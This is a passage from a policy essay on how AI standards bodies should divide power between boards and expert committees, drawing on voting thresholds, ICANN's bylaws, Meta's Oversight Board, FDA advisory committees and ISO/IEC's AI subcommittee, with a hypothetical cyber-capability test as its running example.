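On these numbers, a board should always want the power to amend, but the model assumes that everyone already knows what each rule would do, and a standards body recruits experts because its directors don't know. *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987), which studies the US Congress, argues that a legislature may agree to vote on a committee's bill without amending it because committee members have more reason to study a subject if their conclusions are likely to survive.

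A simplified version of the argument can be applied to the cyber test. Suppose there is no existing rule, and frontier models are equally likely to be poor or good at breaking into networks. The board would want a strictness of 20 if they are poor at it and 60 if they are good. The experts always want 10 points more than the board, so they would want 30 or 70. Nobody knows whether the models are poor or good at it until the experts spend a year testing them.

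Suppose a board wants a rule set at 20 or 60, depending on the results of a year of tests, and its experts want it 10 points higher in either case. If the experts skip the tests, a board that writes its own rule might choose 40, which is 20 points from its ideal and, on average, 20 points from theirs. If they do the tests, a board that can amend their recommendation will learn the results from it and set the rule at 20 or 60. The experts end up 10 points from their ideal, so the tests have gained them 10 points. If the board can only accept or reject, the experts can recommend 30 or 70, and the board will accept because either is better than no rule. The tests have then gained the experts 20 points.

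If the experts would give up 15 points of strictness to avoid running the tests, they will run them only if the board can't amend their draft. The board then gets a rule 10 points from its ideal instead of 20, so it is better off without the power to amend. This works only if the board commits in advance, because once the tests are finished it would rather change the draft, and experts who expect that won't run them.

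The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the tests are cheap, the experts will do them anyway, and the board should keep the power to amend. Experts whose aims differ greatly from the board's are a worse problem. Suppose they want the rule set 30 points higher than the board does, and they find that models are poor at breaking into networks. If they tell the truth, a board that can amend will set the rule at 20, although the experts want 50. If they claim that the models are dangerous, the board will set it at 60, which is much closer to what they want. A sensible board would stop believing them, and nobody would gain from the tests. Adopting whatever they wrote would be worse for the board than guessing, because the rule would always be 30 points higher than the board wants. A board should therefore defer most to experts who want roughly what it wants.

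Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's study of companies, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A director who has the right to decide but doesn't understand the subject will usually follow someone who does. In their model, the board and the experts each put effort into finding out which option is best. If the board finds out, it picks its own favourite. Otherwise, it follows the experts if they have an answer.

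The experts' recommendation decides the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the chance that the board finds an answer itself and *e* is the chance that the experts do. Suppose the experts find an answer 80 per cent of the time. They then decide 40 per cent of cases if the board finds an answer half the time, and 72 per cent if it does so only 10 per cent of the time. The more the board investigates for itself, the less the experts gain from extra effort. A board can encourage that effort by giving the experts the formal right to decide, but it must then accept some decisions it dislikes.

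A right to amend may therefore matter little on a board that rarely investigates anything. Even the IASB, whose members are experts, works from papers in which its staff analyse a problem and recommend an answer. Members normally get these papers at least ten days before the meeting. Part-time directors of an AI body would depend much more on whoever wrote their papers. A board with its own technical staff could question the experts properly, but the experts might then leave more of the work to that staff.

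These theories are about legislatures and companies, and it isn't clear how far they apply to standards bodies. If the board can rewrite the draft, a company may send fewer engineers, but it also has less reason to pack the committee. The theories can't settle whether the loss of expertise would outweigh the reduction in lobbying.

### When amendment is the remedy

The board's case for amending a draft is strongest when the experts have made a mistake. Suppose they set the threshold using simulated networks that some models had already seen in training, and an outside laboratory tells the board. Rejecting the draft would leave a weak rule in place, and sending it back could take months in which developers release more models. If the correction is simple, the board should be able to make it. But the board needs advice from people other than those who made the mistake, or it will probably not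 notice the error.

An expert recommendation can also be technically sound but overlook problems outside the experts' field. A committee of security engineers might write an excellent cyber test that only the richest developers could afford to run, or one that required companies to keep private user data for years. Directors from other backgrounds are more likely to notice these problems. Remanding the recommendation is usually better than amending it, because the engineers can look for a cheaper test that still works, while a board that cuts the expensive parts itself may remove parts the test needs.

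Capture, in which experts serve the companies that a standard is meant to constrain, is harder to fix. Suppose the board wants to change a rule that suits the experts' employers. If the experts must submit a draft by a deadline, the board can amend it to say what the board wants. Without that requirement, they can submit nothing, which leaves the board with nothing to reject, remand or amend. The board therefore needs the power to act alone, or at least to challenge a decision to do nothing.

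Under the IFRS Foundation's rules, when the Interpretations Committee decides that a question doesn't require a new or changed standard, it must explain why, and IASB members can object before the explanation is published. If four or more object, the committee's decision is not published, and the IASB decides how to proceed. An AI standards body could similarly require its experts to explain why they declined to write a test, and let a minority of directors force a review.

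But a captured board can do just as much damage with these powers. If the existing rule is 20, the experts want 80 and the board wants 10, a board that can only accept or reject proposals cannot weaken the rule, because the experts will never propose 10, while a board that can act alone will adopt 10. Member companies hold every seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, so a board like that should have less power over technical text than one with an independent majority.

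A possible compromise is to let the board change some parts of a draft but not others. The IASB has a modest power of this kind, since it can change an interpretation's effective date but not its substance. For a cyber test, the experts could decide how to measure a model's ability to break into networks, and the board could decide what score should delay a release. But the board could then make the test ineffective without changing the method, by raising the threshold from 30 per cent to 90. To prevent this, the experts could recommend a range, say 20 to 40 per cent, with the evidence for each end, and the board would have to choose a figure within it.

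## Supermajority rules for rejecting expert recommendations

A standards body can protect its experts by requiring more than a simple majority of directors to reject an expert draft. Applying the higher threshold to adoption instead protects the existing rule.

Suppose a board of 15 directors receives the experts' draft of the cyber test. If adopting the draft requires more than two-thirds of the board, or 11 votes, any five directors can block it. If the same majority is instead required to reject the draft, any five directors can prevent its rejection.

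ISO/IEC requires a two-thirds vote to adopt a draft standard. This suits a body whose members worry more about adopting a bad standard than keeping an outdated one. But frontier AI often has no existing rule, so a high threshold for adoption favours companies that would rather not be tested at all.

### What the threshold is worth on a board of 15

On the strictness scale from 0 to 100, the existing rule is again 20, the experts want 80 and the median director wants 40. Suppose six of the 15 directors come from AI companies and want to keep the rule at 20. A director accepts any draft at least as close to their ideal as the existing rule is.

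| Directors | Strictness each wants | Strictest rule each accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five strictest | 60 or more | 100 |
| Next two | 50 | 80 |
| Next two | 40 | 60 |
| Six from AI companies | 20 | 20 |

The same board produces three different results:

- If adoption takes 11 votes, the experts need at least two company directors, who accept nothing above 20. The rule stays at 20.
- If adoption takes a simple majority of eight, the median director decides, and the experts get 60, as before.
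- If rejection takes 11 votes, the experts need only five supporters. The fifth-strictest director wants 60 and would accept anything up to 100, so the experts get their full 80.

Eight directors would rather keep the rule at 20 than move to 80. They are a majority of the board, but they are three votes short of the threshold for rejecting the draft. Directors who agree to such a threshold accept that they will sometimes publish standards that most of them oppose.

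The rejection threshold seems to disadvantage the six company directors here only because the experts wrote a strict draft. If company employees dominated the expert group, it might propose a very lax test. The table below shows how many allies the six company directors would need among the other nine.

| Rule | To block a strict draft | To pass a lax draft |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to adopt | 2 | 2 |
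| More than two-thirds to adopt | None | 5 |
| More than two-thirds to reject | 5 | None |

If companies hold six of the 15 seats on a board, a high threshold for adopting drafts gives them a veto, and a high threshold for rejecting drafts lets them push through whatever a friendly expert group sends, even if the other nine directors all object. The simplest protection against both is to cap any one interest at four seats, because the other 11 directors can then adopt or reject a draft without it.

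### Absences, abstentions and recusals

These figures assume that all 15 directors attend and vote. If some are absent or abstain, the result depends on whether the required supermajority is a share of all seats, of directors present, or of votes cast.

If the rule counts all seats, rejection always takes 11 votes, so every absence, vacancy or abstention helps the draft. If it counts directors present, an abstention still helps the draft, but an absence lowers the number of votes opponents need. In the example, eight directors want to reject the draft of 80. If four of its supporters miss the meeting, only 11 directors are present, so eight votes are enough to reject it, although nobody has changed their mind. If the rule counts only votes cast, abstentions also lower the number of votes opponents need.

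The quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, limits how few directors can reject a draft. With a quorum of eight, the six company directors could reject a draft by themselves if only two other directors attended.

Recusals, in which directors sit out a vote because of a conflict of interest, can change the result even more. Suppose the six company directors may not vote on a test that their employers would have to pass. If the rule counts only the nine remaining directors, the experts can get their 80 even under the high adoption threshold, because seven of the nine accept it. But if the rule counts all 15 seats, the nine voters can never produce the required 11 votes, so the board could never adopt a draft under an adoption threshold or reject one under a rejection threshold. A body with many company directors therefore needs to write its conflict rule and its counting rule together.

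### ICANN's rule for policy recommendations

ICANN has a detailed written rule of this kind. Its Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops policy on domain endings such as .com, and the GNSO Council votes on recommendations before they reach ICANN's board. Interest groups choose most of the council's members, so it is only loosely an expert group.

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require the board to adopt a recommendation that the council approved by a supermajority, unless more than two-thirds of the board determines that it "is not in the best interests of the ICANN community or ICANN". If the council approved the recommendation without a supermajority, a simple majority of the board can reject it.

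The council has 20 voting members in two houses. Seven are in the house for contracted parties, the registries that run domain endings and the registrars that sell names. The other 13 are in the house for other businesses and non-commercial users. A supermajority requires two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. With the contracted parties' votes listed first, the minimums are five and nine, six and seven, or four and ten.

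When the board rejects a recommendation, the procedure continues as follows:

1. The board sends the council a Board Statement with its reasons.
2. The council and the board discuss the statement.
3. The council meets again and either affirms its recommendation or modifies it. It sends the result to the board as a Supplemental Recommendation, with an explanation.
4. The board votes again. If the council reached a supermajority this time, rejection again takes more than two-thirds of the board. Otherwise, a simple majority is enough.

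A second rejection ends the procedure. The board can never write its own version, but the council can lose its protection between rounds if a few members give up and vote for a compromise or against the text.

ICANN's board has 16 voting directors, and a "vote of the Board" normally counts only those present. Rejecting a recommendation by more than two-thirds takes 11 votes if all 16 are present, but would take only seven if nine are present, the smallest quorum for a full board. Another clause requires a majority of all directors when the board acts on policies that substantially affect the internet's operation or third parties. If that clause covers rejections as well as adoptions, a rejection needs at least nine votes.

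Absences on this scale occur. ICANN (2023) recorded that four directors were unavailable for a vote in July 2023 on preparations for new domain endings. Nine votes from the other 12 would have been enough to reject a recommendation. Recusals are common too, because many people who understand domain names work for companies that sell them. In a meeting transcript from ICANN (2026), two voting directors sat out decisions on new endings because of their employers' businesses. Rejecting a recommendation would have taken 11 of the 14 remaining votes if the two still counted as present, and 10 if they did not.

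The security experts on ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee, who assess threats to the naming system, have no comparable protection. The board appoints them, and the bylaws set no special threshold for rejecting their advice. ICANN's supermajority rule therefore protects deals between interest groups more than technical findings. An AI safety body that copied the rule would have to decide which of these it wanted to protect.

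### The 60 per cent rule for governments

Governments advise ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee. ICANN's board can reject the committee's consensus advice only by a vote of at least 60 per cent. Consensus here means general agreement without any formal objection, so one government can remove the 60 per cent requirement by formally objecting. If the board departs from advice that lacks consensus, it only has to tell the committee and explain why.

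The 60 per cent threshold adds little protection, since with all 16 directors present it requires 10 votes, one more than a simple majority. After a rejection, the board and the committee must try in good faith to find a solution that both accept. If they fail, the board gives its reasons in a final decision, and the governments, unlike the council, do not get a second vote.

The two rules could also conflict if the council recommends a policy by a supermajority and the governments advise against it by consensus. Rejecting the policy takes 11 of 16 votes, and rejecting the advice takes 10. If the directors split eight to eight, they can't reject either one, and neither clause specifies which takes precedence.

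### Rejections in 2023, 2024 and 2026

The council unanimously adopted a report on new domain endings in February 2021, according to slides from the GNSO (2024). The board accepted most of its recommendations in March 2023 but left 38 pending. On 10 September 2023 it rejected seven of them. ICANN's *Minutes* (2023) list all 16 directors as attending at least part of the meeting. If all 16 were present for the vote, a rejection would have taken 11 votes. Tripti Sinha, the board's chair, then wrote to the council to open the consultation that the bylaws require, listing the seven recommendations by number (Sinha, 2023).

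Four of the seven came back for a second vote:

| Original recommendation | Outcome in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Help poorer applicants with more than the application fee | Adopted after changes |
| Exempt endings that one company keeps for its own use from some rules against abuse | Rejected again |
| Limit the grounds on which ICANN can refuse an application | Rejected again |
| Require a way to review decisions if applicants must promise not to sue | Rejected again |

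The help for poorer applicants survived because the council narrowed it. Domain Incite's *ICANN rejects a whole bunch of new gTLD policy stuff* reports that the board had worried about misuse of money for services such as lawyers. The new text clarified that ICANN did not have to support applicants at every stage. The council also tried to save the exemption for single-company endings by requiring each company to apply for a waiver and take other effective steps against abuse. In ICANN's *June 2024 Scorecard* (2024), the board replied that abuse could still go undetected and harm outside users.

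Because of the legal risk, the board rejected the recommendation on the promise not to sue. But in the same decision it gave the council part of what it wanted by adopting a limited right for applicants and some others to challenge evaluations and appeal the results of formal objections.

Two of the three recommendations that failed twice would have restricted ICANN itself, so the directors were deciding how much discretion and legal protection their own organisation should keep. Domain Incite said most of the 2023 rejections seemed aimed at reducing ICANN's legal or financial exposure. The bylaws allow this because the grounds for rejection include ICANN's interests as well as its community's. Under the same rule, directors of an AI standards body could reject a strict cyber test because a company that failed it might sue. Narrowing the grounds for rejection, for example to factual errors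 or matters outside the body's mission, would probably restrain a board more than raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters.

The most recent rejection was much less contentious. In September 2020 the council approved 18 recommendations for a system to handle requests for domain name owners' private data. They came from an expedited process that requires a supermajority of the council to approve recommendations, so the higher threshold for rejection applied. The board asked for a trial first, and on 12 March 2026 it rejected all 18 as a package. All 16 voting directors had answered the roll call. One, whose company operates a registrar, did not vote, and the transcript records no votes against the motion. The chair took a voice vote without a count, which matters little when nobody objects but would be inadequate in a close vote.

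The GNSO's standing committee had asked for this rejection because it would start the process for writing Supplemental Recommendations, so counting it as a board overruling unwilling experts would be misleading. Still, Sinha (2026) told the council that the board expected four elements in the new version, including compulsory participation by registrars and agreed timelines for answering urgent requests. If the board had enough votes to reject that version too, it could come close to amending the text.

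Domain Incite wrote that ICANN's board rarely has trouble reaching two-thirds. If so, the threshold may restrain the board less than the bylaws suggest, since a supermajority rule only matters when directors disagree. The reconsideration stage seems to have had more effect, at least on the help for poorer applicants. But we can't tell from the rejections how often the rule worked. If directors adopted a recommendation because they knew they had only nine or ten votes to reject it, the records would show an ordinary adoption.

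### Errors, delay and pressure on the experts' vote

Requiring a supermajority to reject recommendations protects bad drafts as well as good ones. If the cyber test used networks that some models had seen in training, as in the earlier example, five of 15 directors could still block its rejection. Once the test took effect, a board that can act only on recommendations would have to wait for the experts to propose a replacement.

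In May 2026 ICANN's GNSO Council voted for a process to "un-adopt" recommendations that ICANN's board has already adopted. The GNSO's Intellectual Property Constituency voted against it, arguing that the process was contrary to the bylaws and would support the view that ICANN cannot finish its work on time (IPC, 2026). The complaint about delay is reasonable, because people who lost an argument could use such a process to reopen it. For an AI test, a safer remedy might be to let a simple majority of directors suspend a faulty standard for 90 days while the experts correct it, after which it would take effect again automatically.

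A board can also delay a recommendation without any votes to reject it. Under ICANN's procedure, directors should preferably discuss a recommendation by their second meeting after receiving the report, but the recommendation does not take effect if they decide nothing. The board issued the 2023 rejections two and a half years after the council's vote, and the 2026 rejection five and a half years after. Some of that time went into useful work, including the trial, but a cyber test delayed that long would be obsolete. A body could avoid this by having each draft take effect after, say, 60 days unless the board has rejected it.

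A high threshold on the board also gives companies a reason to try to influence the experts' vote instead. At ICANN, seven opponents spread across the council's two houses can be enough to deny a recommendation its supermajority, even though it still passes. The board then needs nine votes to reject it instead of 11, if all 16 directors are present. Four opponents in the house for registries and registrars can defeat a recommendation, because it needs a majority of both houses. Registries and registrars hold six of that house's seven votes, so they can stop a policy before the board sees it.

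The same thing could happen in the cyber example. Suppose nine experts write the test, and the higher threshold for rejection applies only if at least six of them support the draft. If four experts who work for AI companies vote against it, only five support it, and a simple majority of directors can reject it. Eight directors already prefer 20 to 80, so the most the experts can now get is 60. The companies have weakened the rule by 20 points without changing any director's preferences.

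If the board needs 11 votes to reject a draft but only eight to replace the experts, it can also get around the supermajority rule by replacing them and waiting for a draft it likes. The threshold for appointing or dismissing experts should therefore be at least as high as the threshold for rejecting their work. ICANN's board cannot do this to the GNSO Council, because the interest groups and a separate nominating committee choose the council's members.

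A board that could change the threshold itself, as the Financial Accounting Foundation's trustees did in 2002, would not need to do any of this. ICANN's directors would find it harder to change their threshold, because the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups act together, can reject changes to the bylaws. It can also remove directors, including the whole board except the president.

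## Written reasons for rejecting a recommendation

Even under a supermajority rule, directors who have the votes can reject an expert recommendation without explaining why. Some bodies therefore also require a written rationale for the decision, such as ICANN's Board Statement. The board can still reject the recommendation, but having to record its reasons makes an arbitrary refusal more embarrassing and gives an appeal panel something to examine.

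### What the duty has to specify

Suppose the experts recommend the 30 per cent threshold for the cyber test, and the board rejects it. If the rules only require the board to "give reasons", it could comply by sending a two-line email to the chair of the expert group six months later.

The directors who voted to reject the recommendation should write the rationale, or at least sign it. If lawyers write it after the vote, they may give the reasons that are easiest to defend instead of the ones that persuaded the directors. Directors who voted to reject for different reasons should state them separately, and those who lost the vote should be able to publish a dissent, as members of the International Accounting Standards Board can.

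The board should address its written reasons to the experts, who need them to revise their draft, and send the same text to the body's members and the public. Otherwise it could give different audiences different reasons, such as telling the experts that their evidence was weak and journalists that the test was too expensive.

The deadline for publishing reasons should fall before the refusal takes effect. If a developer can release its model the day after the board's vote, reasons published 60 days later can only help with the next model.

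The rule should also require the board to answer each of the experts' main findings, because otherwise it could reply to the weakest one and ignore the rest. A useful answer separates disagreement about facts from disagreement about how much risk to accept, and names any directors whose employers would benefit from the rejection. Some details of a cyber test would help attackers, so the board might publish a shortened version and give the full text to the experts and the appeal panel. Someone outside the board should approve the cuts, because the board could also use secrecy to hide a bad argument.

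Finally, there has to be a consequence if the rationale is late, missing or poor. A body could rely on bad publicity, treat the refusal as invalid until the reasons appear, or let the recommendation take effect if no reasons appear within 30 days. Anyone can notice that a rationale is missing, but someone has to judge whether it is poor, and a board that judges its own rationales will probably accept them all.

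### Notices, replies and rationales that others can review

A bare notice records only that the board rejected a recommendation and when. Outsiders can use it to count rejections but not to judge whether they were justified. In a point-by-point reply, the board answers each recommendation separately. This makes it harder to skip one, but each answer may still be a single sentence that gives no real reason.

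A reviewable rationale contains enough evidence and reasoning for a court or an appeal panel to check the decision. The panel doesn't need to know much about hacking to check whether the board used a permitted ground, whether its evidence supports its claims and whether it answered the experts' main findings. The panel should consider only the reasons the board gave at the time, so that the board's lawyers can't supply better ones during the appeal. If the rationale fails these checks, the panel can cancel the refusal and return the matter to the board, which may then refuse again for better reasons. A court may not have even this power over a voluntary standards organisation, unless a law, a contract or the organisation's own rules give someone the right to challenge its decisions.

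Many corporate governance codes rely on a duty called "comply or explain". A listed company must either follow a provision of the code, such as one on independent directors, or explain publicly why it has not. Shareholders usually judge the explanation. The arrangement is sensible where one rule doesn't suit every company, but it depends on shareholders reading the explanations and being willing to act on bad ones. The people most at risk from an AI model usually own no shares in its developer, so an AI standards body that copied the arrangement would need someone else to judge the explanations.

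### Two refusals of the same threshold

An inadequate rationale for refusing the 30 per cent threshold might read:

> The board thanks the expert group for its thorough work. It has decided not to adopt the proposed threshold, which does not currently strike the right balance between safety and innovation. The board will keep the matter under review.

An adequate one might read:

> The board accepts the test method but rejects, by 11 votes to 4, the 30 per cent threshold for delaying a release. The experts relied on a model that broke into 14 of 40 simulated networks (35 per cent). It broke into nine of the 12 networks running software that no longer receives security updates, but only five of the other 28 (18 per cent). The experts replied that real companies also run old software. We agree, but they gave no evidence that the share is close to 12 in 40. We do not dispute their finding that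 the model needed no human help. Two directors work for developers whose models would fail the test, and both voted to reject. We ask the experts to survey real networks and report by 1 March, when we will vote again. Until then, developers should tell us about any score above 18 per cent before release. The expert group may appeal within 30 days.

The inadequate version would fit almost any recommendation, so the experts can't learn from it what to change. The adequate version may still be wrong, because 12 in 40 may be realistic for hospitals, and the board hasn't explained what score it would find unacceptable. But the board's opponents can check the numbers, and the experts know what evidence to collect.

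### How Meta answers its Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has publicly answered outside advisers for several years. It announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the board chose its first cases in October 2020, according to the board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The board's 21 members review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. In this report's terms, they are closer to an expert group than to a governing board, because Meta's executives still run the company.

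The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, whether the review was full, short or urgent (Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*). Its policy recommendations are not binding, but Meta has committed to answering each one publicly within 60 days. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 65 decisions and 558,235 appeals for 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Most users can therefore benefit from the Board only if Meta accepts a recommendation.

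The Indian Express' *AI deepfakes during war* (2026) reported that on 10 March 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up an AI-generated video. The video falsely showed severe damage in the Israeli city of Haifa during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Board held that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label and called for new rules on AI-generated content. Meta had to follow the ruling on the video but could reject the call for new rules.

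Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* table, updated on 7 August 2026, lists seven replies dated 8 May, just within the 60-day limit. Meta agreed to implement three recommendations in part, said it already followed another, and was still assessing whether two were feasible. It refused to write a separate standard for AI-generated content. Meta's label for this refusal, "No Further Action", covers both recommendations it considers infeasible and those it disagrees with, so a reader cannot tell from the label which applied. Meta follows up individual recommendations in more detail in an appendix to its half-yearly reports, sometimes grouping similar ones.

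The 60-day limit applies to the reply, not the decision. Meta's reply to a recommendation that it remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct is dated 20 June 2025. More than 13 months later, Meta's table still listed the company as assessing whether this was feasible, although deleting one word is not technically difficult. A company that keeps assessing a recommendation can avoid both accepting it and defending a refusal, so a duty to give reasons also needs a deadline for the final answer.

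Meta and the Oversight Board agreed to replace quarterly progress reports with half-yearly ones, partly because of Meta's limited resources.

The Oversight Board has graded Meta's answers separately from the company's actions. In 2021 it found that automated systems were wrongly removing posts about breast cancer, and recommended that Meta regularly audit a sample of automated removals. An older Oversight Board report rated Meta's answer "Not Comprehensive" and recorded that Meta had claimed to do the work without publishing proof. An AI standards body could similarly let its experts grade its own board's reasons for rejecting a recommendation, though a poor grade would matter more if it triggered an appeal.

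### Counting the recommendations Meta accepted

The Oversight Board's data team does its own tracking and asks Meta for proof. Its latest full breakdown covers the period from January 2021 to 18 August 2025:

| Status, as the Oversight Board classified it | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
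| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta claims to have done it, or to do it already, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The Oversight Board summarised these results by saying that Meta had implemented, was working on or already did 74 per cent of its 317 recommendations. (The rows add up to 315, and those categories to 77 per cent.) By December 2025, the Board was claiming that Meta had "implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Its own breakdown does not support this, since only 107 of the 315, or 34 per cent, had published proof of even partial implementation in August.

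Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a still higher figure, stating that the company had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. This figure counts a promise to assess the feasibility of a recommendation the same as carrying it out.

More recent replies suggest that Meta still refuses few recommendations outright. Its table lists 24 replies dated between January and 7 August 2026. Meta promised to implement four recommendations fully and 11 in part. It said it was already following four others, was still assessing three, and refused two. These are Meta's own labels, and most of the promised work was unfinished.

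Both organisations have reasons to count generously, since the Oversight Board wants to show that it has influence and Meta wants to look cooperative. A count also gives a clearer help page the same weight as a change to the rules for billions of users. Designers of an AI body should probably worry most about the recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed, because a company that answers an easier question than the one its advisers asked doesn't have to justify a refusal. The number of these recommendations grew from 16 to 26 between the 2023 and 2024 annual reports, while outright refusals fell from 47 to 46.

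Some accepted recommendations had large effects. Meta used to remove many posts that called people it had designated as dangerous "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr". The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule, the Oversight Board's data team found that the daily number of posts containing the word, among those with over 50,000 views, rose by 19.5 per cent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so events in the news could explain part of the increase.

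When Meta doesn't act on a recommendation, the Oversight Board can do little except repeat it. After Meta wrongly removed posts about abortion, the Board asked it to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided the data. The Board argues only that publicity may sometimes lead to a remedy later, which seems a fair description of what published reasons can do when the body that made the recommendation can't enforce it.

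### FDA decisions against expert votes

Disagreements are easier to count when experts vote on a specific question and the organisation they advise then decides it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but the votes are not binding. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes from 2008 to 2015 with the agency's actions. It covered 376 of the 404 meetings with votes, and 72 per cent of those concerned a product's first approval, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019).

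The FDA went against its advisers in 22 per cent of cases, or roughly 83 meetings. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reported that the agency did this less often when the experts were unanimous. Unanimous advice may rest on better evidence or be more embarrassing to ignore.

When the FDA disagreed with its advisory committees, it took the more restrictive course about three-quarters of the time, according to BioSpace's *A Look at the Relationship Between FDA Advisory Committees, the Agency*. Zhang and colleagues found that in these cases the FDA tended to be less willing than its advisers to approve new products, but also less willing to make safety changes, so the restrictive course was not always the cautious one. They could count the disagreements because the votes and decisions were public. The count does not explain the agency's motives, but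 they raised institutional and reputational concerns as possible influences.

A later study, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023), gives a somewhat different picture. It examined 409 meetings of committees on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88 per cent of FDA actions matched the votes. The FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, especially after negative votes, and usually did not consult them again before approving a drug they had voted against (*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency). Some of those approvals may have followed new trial data, in which case the FDA wasn't really overriding its advisers, but advisers who weren't consulted again had no chance to say whether the data changed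 their minds.

Neither percentage is a good target for an AI standards body, because the FDA has its own scientists and a part-time board of directors usually does not. The FDA also convened its committees less often over time, even though it mostly followed their advice. An AI board that has to explain every recommendation it rejects could likewise ask its experts fewer questions to avoid that work. Its rules should therefore list the decisions that require expert advice, and require the board to go back to the experts if it later wants to approve something they opposed.

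### Similar oversight for AI companies

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of that board, argue that AI developers should set up independent bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasoning. They were responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for legislation and more self-governance by the industry. They agree that laws are necessary but think legislators will always be a generation of technology behind, so someone has to act in the meantime.

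Yoshino and Lemos want a company's oversight body to have irrevocable funding, members from around the world, and fixed, staggered terms that end early only for cause. Some of its decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. The body would also judge the company by standards that executives cannot change for convenience, such as earlier public commitments or international human rights law. As evidence that the model works, Yoshino and Lemos cite Meta's adoption of roughly 75 per cent of recommendations, in whole or in part, a figure they attribute to the Oversight Board. The breakdown above suggests their reading is too optimistic. The evidence for binding rulings is stronger, since the Oversight Board has issued more than 200 and reports that Meta has honoured them.

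The Oversight Board's funding is less secure than the word "irrevocable" suggests. Meta cannot take back money it has already put into the board's trust, but it can decide how much to add. In May 2026 it promised another $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts, might stop paying after 2028 and had been referring fewer cases. An AI company could avoid this funding problem by paying for ten years in advance, or by agreeing to a fee that rises automatically with its revenue.

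Meta also controls what the Oversight Board may work on. According to Tolomia (2026), who relays reporting by Engadget in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, the Board has tried to work with AI companies, but this would require changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved forward with. Yoshino and Lemos ask for a remit that can adapt to new problems, but a company whose approval is needed for every extension can keep its newest products outside that remit.

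The biggest weakness is that Meta can change its policies without the Oversight Board's agreement. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board criticised Meta that April for acting "hastily". It also recommended that Meta study how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and report on its progress every six months. In August 2026, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible.

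Meta did ask for advice in November 2025 on whether to extend Community Notes, the system in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States. The Oversight Board's opinion warned of risks in repressive countries and war zones but did not tell Meta to stop (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Meta had made the change in the United States more than a year before the opinion. An AI developer would be doing the equivalent if it raised its threshold for a dangerous cyber capability from 30 to 60 per cent, released the model, and then consulted its advisers about the next one.

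Outside standards would help prevent this only if they were specific enough. Human rights law covers in detail when a platform may restrict speech, but it doesn't specify how many simulated networks a model may break into before release, so an AI oversight body would need technical standards from another source. Yoshino and Lemos also leave open which AI decisions should be binding. Meta gives up little when it has to restore one post. A developer might accept a binding ruling on one chatbot answer just as easily, but a ruling that delayed a new model could cost it far more, so it would have the strongest reason to insist that rulings of that kind be only advisory.

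## Ballots, board review and appeals at ISO, IEC, IEEE and ANSI

At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote on whether to approve a finished AI standard, so no board at either organization can refuse it. Meta's executives, by contrast, can refuse the Oversight Board's recommendations as long as they reply. At IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, a board votes on every standard, but its members may judge only the process the experts followed, not the quality of the text.

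### Countries, experts and the chair of SC 42

ISO and IEC write AI standards through a subcommittee called SC 42, which first met in April 2018 and reports to JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42's subjects include data, trustworthiness, testing and ethical concerns, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

The members of SC 42 are countries, not companies, and each has one vote regardless of the size of its AI industry. Participating members must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members.

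The experts who write a draft don't represent the countries that appointed them. BIS, the Indian standards body, explains that its registered experts help develop the working draft, but a national "mirror committee" gives India's opinion on the later drafts. An Indian engineer could therefore help set a threshold for the cyber test, and India could then vote against that threshold.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, supplies SC 42's committee manager. A subcommittee's secretariat nominates its chair, and two-thirds of the parent committee's participating members who vote must approve the choice. Wael William Diab, an American, became SC 42's first chair and still held the post in November 2024. Under ISO/IEC rules, a chair can lead the same committee for no more than nine years, has no vote and must set aside national loyalties. But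 the chair judges whether there is consensus, so the country that runs the secretariat has some influence over which drafts reach a ballot.

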